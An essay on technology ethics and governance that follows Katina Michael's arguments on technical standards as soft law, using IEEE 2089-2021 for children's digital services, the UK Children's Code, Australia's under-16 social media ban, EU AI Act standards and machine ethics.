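Fisher's method requires a laboratory to admit an outsider, which military laboratories often refuse to do. Michael, Love and Wajcman (2017) discuss military work in *Speaking Out Against Socially Destructive Technologies*, a guest editorial for an issue dedicated to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. They note that many military projects are developed in secret and later reach consumers in a modified form, including satellite navigation, drones and the radio-frequency identification used in chip implants. By the time the public can discuss such a technology, much of its design is already fixed and expensive to change.

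Wiener had worked on a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he refused money from the US Department of Defense and any work that might contribute to weapons. He also went public with his concerns. In 1949 he warned the head of the car workers' union that automation could cause large-scale unemployment. He probably lost influence because of his stance, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose someone else to run its new cybernetics research.

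The version of the editorial that Technology and Society published online proposes five questions for engineers and their students: who is directing innovation, what motivates them, how they are shaping society, how other people can gain influence, and what government and industry are telling the public. An outsider can answer some of these for a consumer product but hardly any for a classified one. The three authors were sceptical of companies that regulate themselves. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had recently formed a partnership on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and the three complained that its members and activities were "shrouded in mystery". They called for more transparency and a larger role for outside experts and the public.

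That remedy would work if a company chose to adopt it or a government forced it to. It works much less well for a secret weapon. An armed force can give lawyers and engineers security clearance to review the design, which covers some of the legal and ethical analysis. But it can't bring in the civilians who might be near the target, whose knowledge co-design is supposed to add.

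## How standards and law are meant to enforce early analysis

Most engineers don't work on secret weapons and can usually talk to the people their products affect, but they need an employer who gives them time to do it. Spiekermann and two colleagues surveyed 124 engineers about privacy and security, as Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* (2019). Many thought both were important but disliked working on them and struggled with their own organisations over it.

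According to her IEEE SSIT biography, Michael calls for better design together with technical standards, policies and "regulation that is enforceable", so she doesn't rely on engineers' goodwill.

### Soft law and the pacing problem

Hard law means binding rules, such as treaties and acts of parliament. Soft law means standards, guidelines and declarations that shape conduct without being legally binding in themselves. Michael counts technical standards as soft law that supplements hard law.

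The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A parliament may spend years on a bill about a type of app, while a company can redesign its app in a week. Michael argues that technical standards "can have the most immediate effect on the pacing problem" because companies develop products so quickly.

Michael's example is IEEE 2089-2021, a standard for digital services that children use. She chaired the group that wrote it. The vice chair was Beeban Kidron, a member of the British House of Lords and chair of the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity whose principles the standard adopts. Michael told IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) that the standard describes a process rather than hardware or protocols. An inspector therefore has to check compliance by looking at how the company made its decisions, not by measuring the product, as one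 might with an electrical plug.

### One feature under IEEE 2089-2021

Suppose a company is building a photo-sharing app with a map that shows each user's live location to all their contacts. The map is on from the moment a user joins.

The team first has to find out whether children will use the app. An adults-only rule in the terms of service doesn't exempt it, because the IEEE (2021) standard covers any service that people under 18 are likely to access, even if the company doesn't want them. The team can look at its usage data, research on similar apps, or surveys. If children do use the app, the company can verify users' ages with a document or estimate them from evidence such as behaviour. These checks should be proportionate to the risk. Alternatively, the company can make the service suitable for everyone. For example, if the map is off by default for all users, nobody has to prove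 their age to get the safer setting.

Next, the team consults children and parents to work out how the map affects children. It has to consider both normal use, such as friends using the map to meet at the park, and misuse, such as an adult posing as a teenager to find out where a child lives.

Michael wants companies to carry out child rights impact assessments at this stage. Before anyone acts on a planned decision, the assessment compares it with the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. For the map, the rights to privacy and protection count against it, and the right to spend time with friends counts in its favour. The main clauses of IEEE 2089 don't require an assessment under that name, but the team must take account of the Convention when it explores the effects on children. If two rights conflict, the child's best interests come first.

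The team records what it finds in an age-appropriate register, which it keeps for the life of the product. An entry for the map might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Aspect | Live location, visible to all contacts |
| Hazard | A stranger learns where a child lives or goes to school |
| Scale of impact | Severe, for any child who has accepted an unknown contact |
| Limit of tolerable risk | No stranger can learn a child's home or school |
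| Design chosen | No live map for children, who can send one friend a location that expires after an hour |
| Trial with children | Some sent their location to the wrong person, so the app now asks them to confirm |
| Observations after launch | Children share screenshots of locations in group chats |
| Person responsible | A named risk manager |

Before launch, the team must remove or reduce any harm that exceeds the limit of tolerable risk. The standard also requires the company to keep features that reduce privacy off by default, and to make any feature it has identified as dangerous unavailable to children. After launch, the team collects feedback at regular intervals and adds new hazards, such as the screenshots, to the register. It then deals with them in the next redesign.

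A company could follow all this and change very little. It decides for itself how much risk is tolerable and how often to hold reviews. It doesn't have to consult an expert on children, one employee can hold several of the required roles, and it only has to "consider" publishing its early findings and the register. Unless the register is published or audited, outsiders can't tell whether it was prepared carefully.

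Autoscrolling would be a harder test of the standard than the map, because a company that depends on advertising loses little by hiding a map from children but much more if they stop scrolling. The standard requires companies to turn off by default persuasive features that push engagement, and to protect children from features that prolong use, particularly at night.

### Who makes a voluntary standard binding

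Using any IEEE standard is "wholly voluntary", and IEEE warns that conforming to one doesn't amount to complying with the law. A standard gains force when someone with power refers to it. A legislature can write it into an act, or a regulator can accept it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. A buyer can also put it in a contract, as IEEE 2089 provides. For instance, a school system could refuse to buy learning software from a supplier that had no register.

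Vendors of age checks already use technical standards to show customers that they have been diligent, while regulators do little to enforce the rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights experts should engage in age assurance standards*.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted a version of IEEE 2089 with more detail on risk assessment and minimum standards for age checks (5Rights Foundation, *CEN-CENELEC adopts key guidance for companies to design for children*). The charity would also like IEEE 2089 to be the basis of a standard under the EU's Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a very large platform's worldwide turnover. *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (Böswald, 2025) uses the heading "Voluntary, Until It Isn't" to describe how the act uses soft law.

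### What the UK Children's Code changed

The UK Children's Code explains how online services that children are likely to use should comply with data protection law. It calls for private profiles and for geolocation to be off by default. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, wrote the code because Parliament required it to.

The dates do not fit Michael's claim well, because in this case the law came before the standard. The UK code came into force in September 2020, and the regulator began to take it into account a year later, according to ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023). IEEE approved its standard on 9 November 2021, and the standard's definition of "age appropriate" refers to the UK code. The standard could still have an effect sooner in countries with no such law.

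Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, recorded 128 child-safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat made between 2017 and 2024. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, points out that 42 of them came in 2021, when companies had to start complying. About half of the 128 were changes to default settings. The timing suggests that the code mattered, though a new help page and a redesigned feed each count as one change.

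In *Children's code strategy* (2025), the ICO also reviews the first year of its own campaign, launched in April 2024. The campaign used the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff and engaged with 32 platforms. Eight platforms made changes, affecting at least 747,000 children, or 6 per cent of those aged 3 to 17. The reviewers interviewed only three platforms about their reasons. Two credited the campaign at least partly for their changes, and the third said that the prospect of regulatory action had influenced its decision. By August 2026 the ICO's count had risen to nearly 5 million child users, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026), though this may count children who use several platforms more than once.

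Some of these changes resemble the fix for the imaginary map. For example, X removed the option for under-18s to share their location, according to the ICO's *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026).

The latest evidence is less encouraging. For 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), Wood recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. Only five platforms answered his requests for information. At the four large companies, the most common change had been a safer default, but now it was a tool that someone has to switch on, usually a parental control. Unlike a safer default, a parental control doesn't protect a child whose parents have never opened the settings menu.

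These counts also don't show that children are safer. Of the 70 platforms, 46 had some form of age check, but Posos Devrani cites a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which about a third of children said they had got around one, and more than a quarter of parents had let their children do so.

Much of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the code's success. The ICO was reviewing itself, Wood used to work there, and 5Rights campaigned for the code and helps run the research centre that published both of his reports. But Wood's second report is critical of the results, which makes it more credible.

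Posos Devrani blames part of the problem on a more recent law, the Online Safety Act. Under it, a platform that follows the codes of the communications regulator, Ofcom, counts as having met its underlying safety duty. She argues that this makes the codes a maximum for what platforms do. IEEE 2089 is presented as a minimum, but it would also become a maximum if a government gave it the same legal status.

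### Australia's ban and Europe's late standards

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is a large effect for a new law, although the figure is for accounts, and some of their owners will have opened new ones.

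A minimum age requires much less design analysis than the UK code does. A company can comply by keeping 15-year-olds out while leaving autoscrolling unchanged for 16-year-olds. Younger children can also still watch YouTube videos without an account, where the company knows less about their age. Supporters can reply that the platforms had years to redesign their products and that a ban protects children in the meantime. Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026), who reviewed the options for Dutch policymakers considering a similar step, note that EU law already offers children strong safeguards on paper, which suggests that enforcement is weaker.

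The Australian law also shows that hard law can be passed quickly. Parliament passed the bill in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and gave platforms a year to prepare.

Standards can be slow, too. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and left much of the technical detail for high-risk systems to standards from CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules beyond their planned start in August 2026, partly because companies had no standards to work from.

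This counts against Michael's claim as a general rule. Standards may outpace law mainly while they have little legal force. A company that follows an official European standard under the AI Act can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements, so companies, regulators and campaigners have good reason to fight over every clause. Much less depended on IEEE 2089, and only eleven people voted in the IEEE's ballot on it.

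### AI systems with more than one use

In *AI in Cybersecurity* (2023), Michael, Abbas and Roussos describe several paradoxes of AI. Automation is supposed to reduce human work, but people have to get more closely involved to make sense of the results. AI displaces workers but also creates new jobs, some of them supporting the newly unemployed. Generative AI takes control of the creative process away from people but also gives them new ways to create.

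The three authors concentrate on a fourth paradox, that the same techniques can serve the public good or do harm. A model that has learned what normal traffic looks like on a company's network can spot an intruder within milliseconds. But attackers can use AI too, and can feed the defender's model misleading data until it malfunctions. Too little AI leaves the network exposed, while too much gives attackers more targets. The authors add that some uses emerge only after deployment, too late to be included in the original assessment.

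A single assessment before release can cover less of a general-purpose AI model's use than of a heart monitor's. A heart monitor has one main job, so its designers can list most of the people it affects. Each entry in an IEEE 2089 register also describes a particular context of use. A general-purpose model has too many contexts for its developer to list, and the same request to find flaws in a program may come from the program's owner or a thief. The developer can still test for dangerous abilities before release. After that, a school or hospital that installs the model needs its own assessment, and the developer needs to repeat the tests when it gives the model new tools.

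Repeated assessment helps only if the developer can still change the product. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. The company can't recall those copies, so the assessment before release matters much more.

The law also has gaps. Posos Devrani notes that some chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act, that the ICO hasn't updated the Children's Code for AI, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't presume a system is high-risk just because children are likely to use it. American lawsuits over child suicides may have pushed chatbot companies to make some safety changes, but such lawsuits start only after the harm that early analysis is supposed to prevent.

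### Ethical machines and the people who build them

Winfield and colleagues divide the ethics of AI into two branches. The larger concerns how the people who develop, make and operate AI systems should behave, and the smaller, machine ethics, concerns how the machines themselves could behave ethically.

In one experiment, a robot sat in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. If the adviser suggested a medicine that the patient had reacted badly to before, the robot could object. Putting that rule into the robot is machine ethics, while governing the robot's makers means asking who chose the rule, who tested it, whether the robot keeps a record of its decisions, and who is responsible for a missed warning.

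The authors used a scale from the philosopher James Moor to classify machines. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid unethical outcomes, while an explicit one can reason about ethics. They recommended that all AI systems and robots undergo an ethical risk assessment and then be redesigned to reduce the risks found, which would make them implicit ethical agents. They were much more cautious about explicit agents. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories, and considered real-world versions "neither inevitable nor imminent".

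That judgement is now out of date. Chatbots that people use every day discuss moral questions, weigh competing considerations and refuse some requests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. People may dispute whether this is ethical reasoning in Moor's sense, but it is far more flexible than a rule about medicines.

Since 2019, IEEE has published several standards that were then drafts, including IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, and the EU has passed its AI Act. But two of the paper's proposals for explicit agents have proved difficult. The paper called for a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives to scrutinise the machine's rules, but AI companies mostly set their own rules and choose whom to consult about them. It also called for a probationary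 period in which people would review every ethical decision the machine made. A panel could read the few dozen decisions a care robot on one ward might make in a day, but a popular chatbot makes far too many, so its developer has to review a sample or use another AI system to check them.
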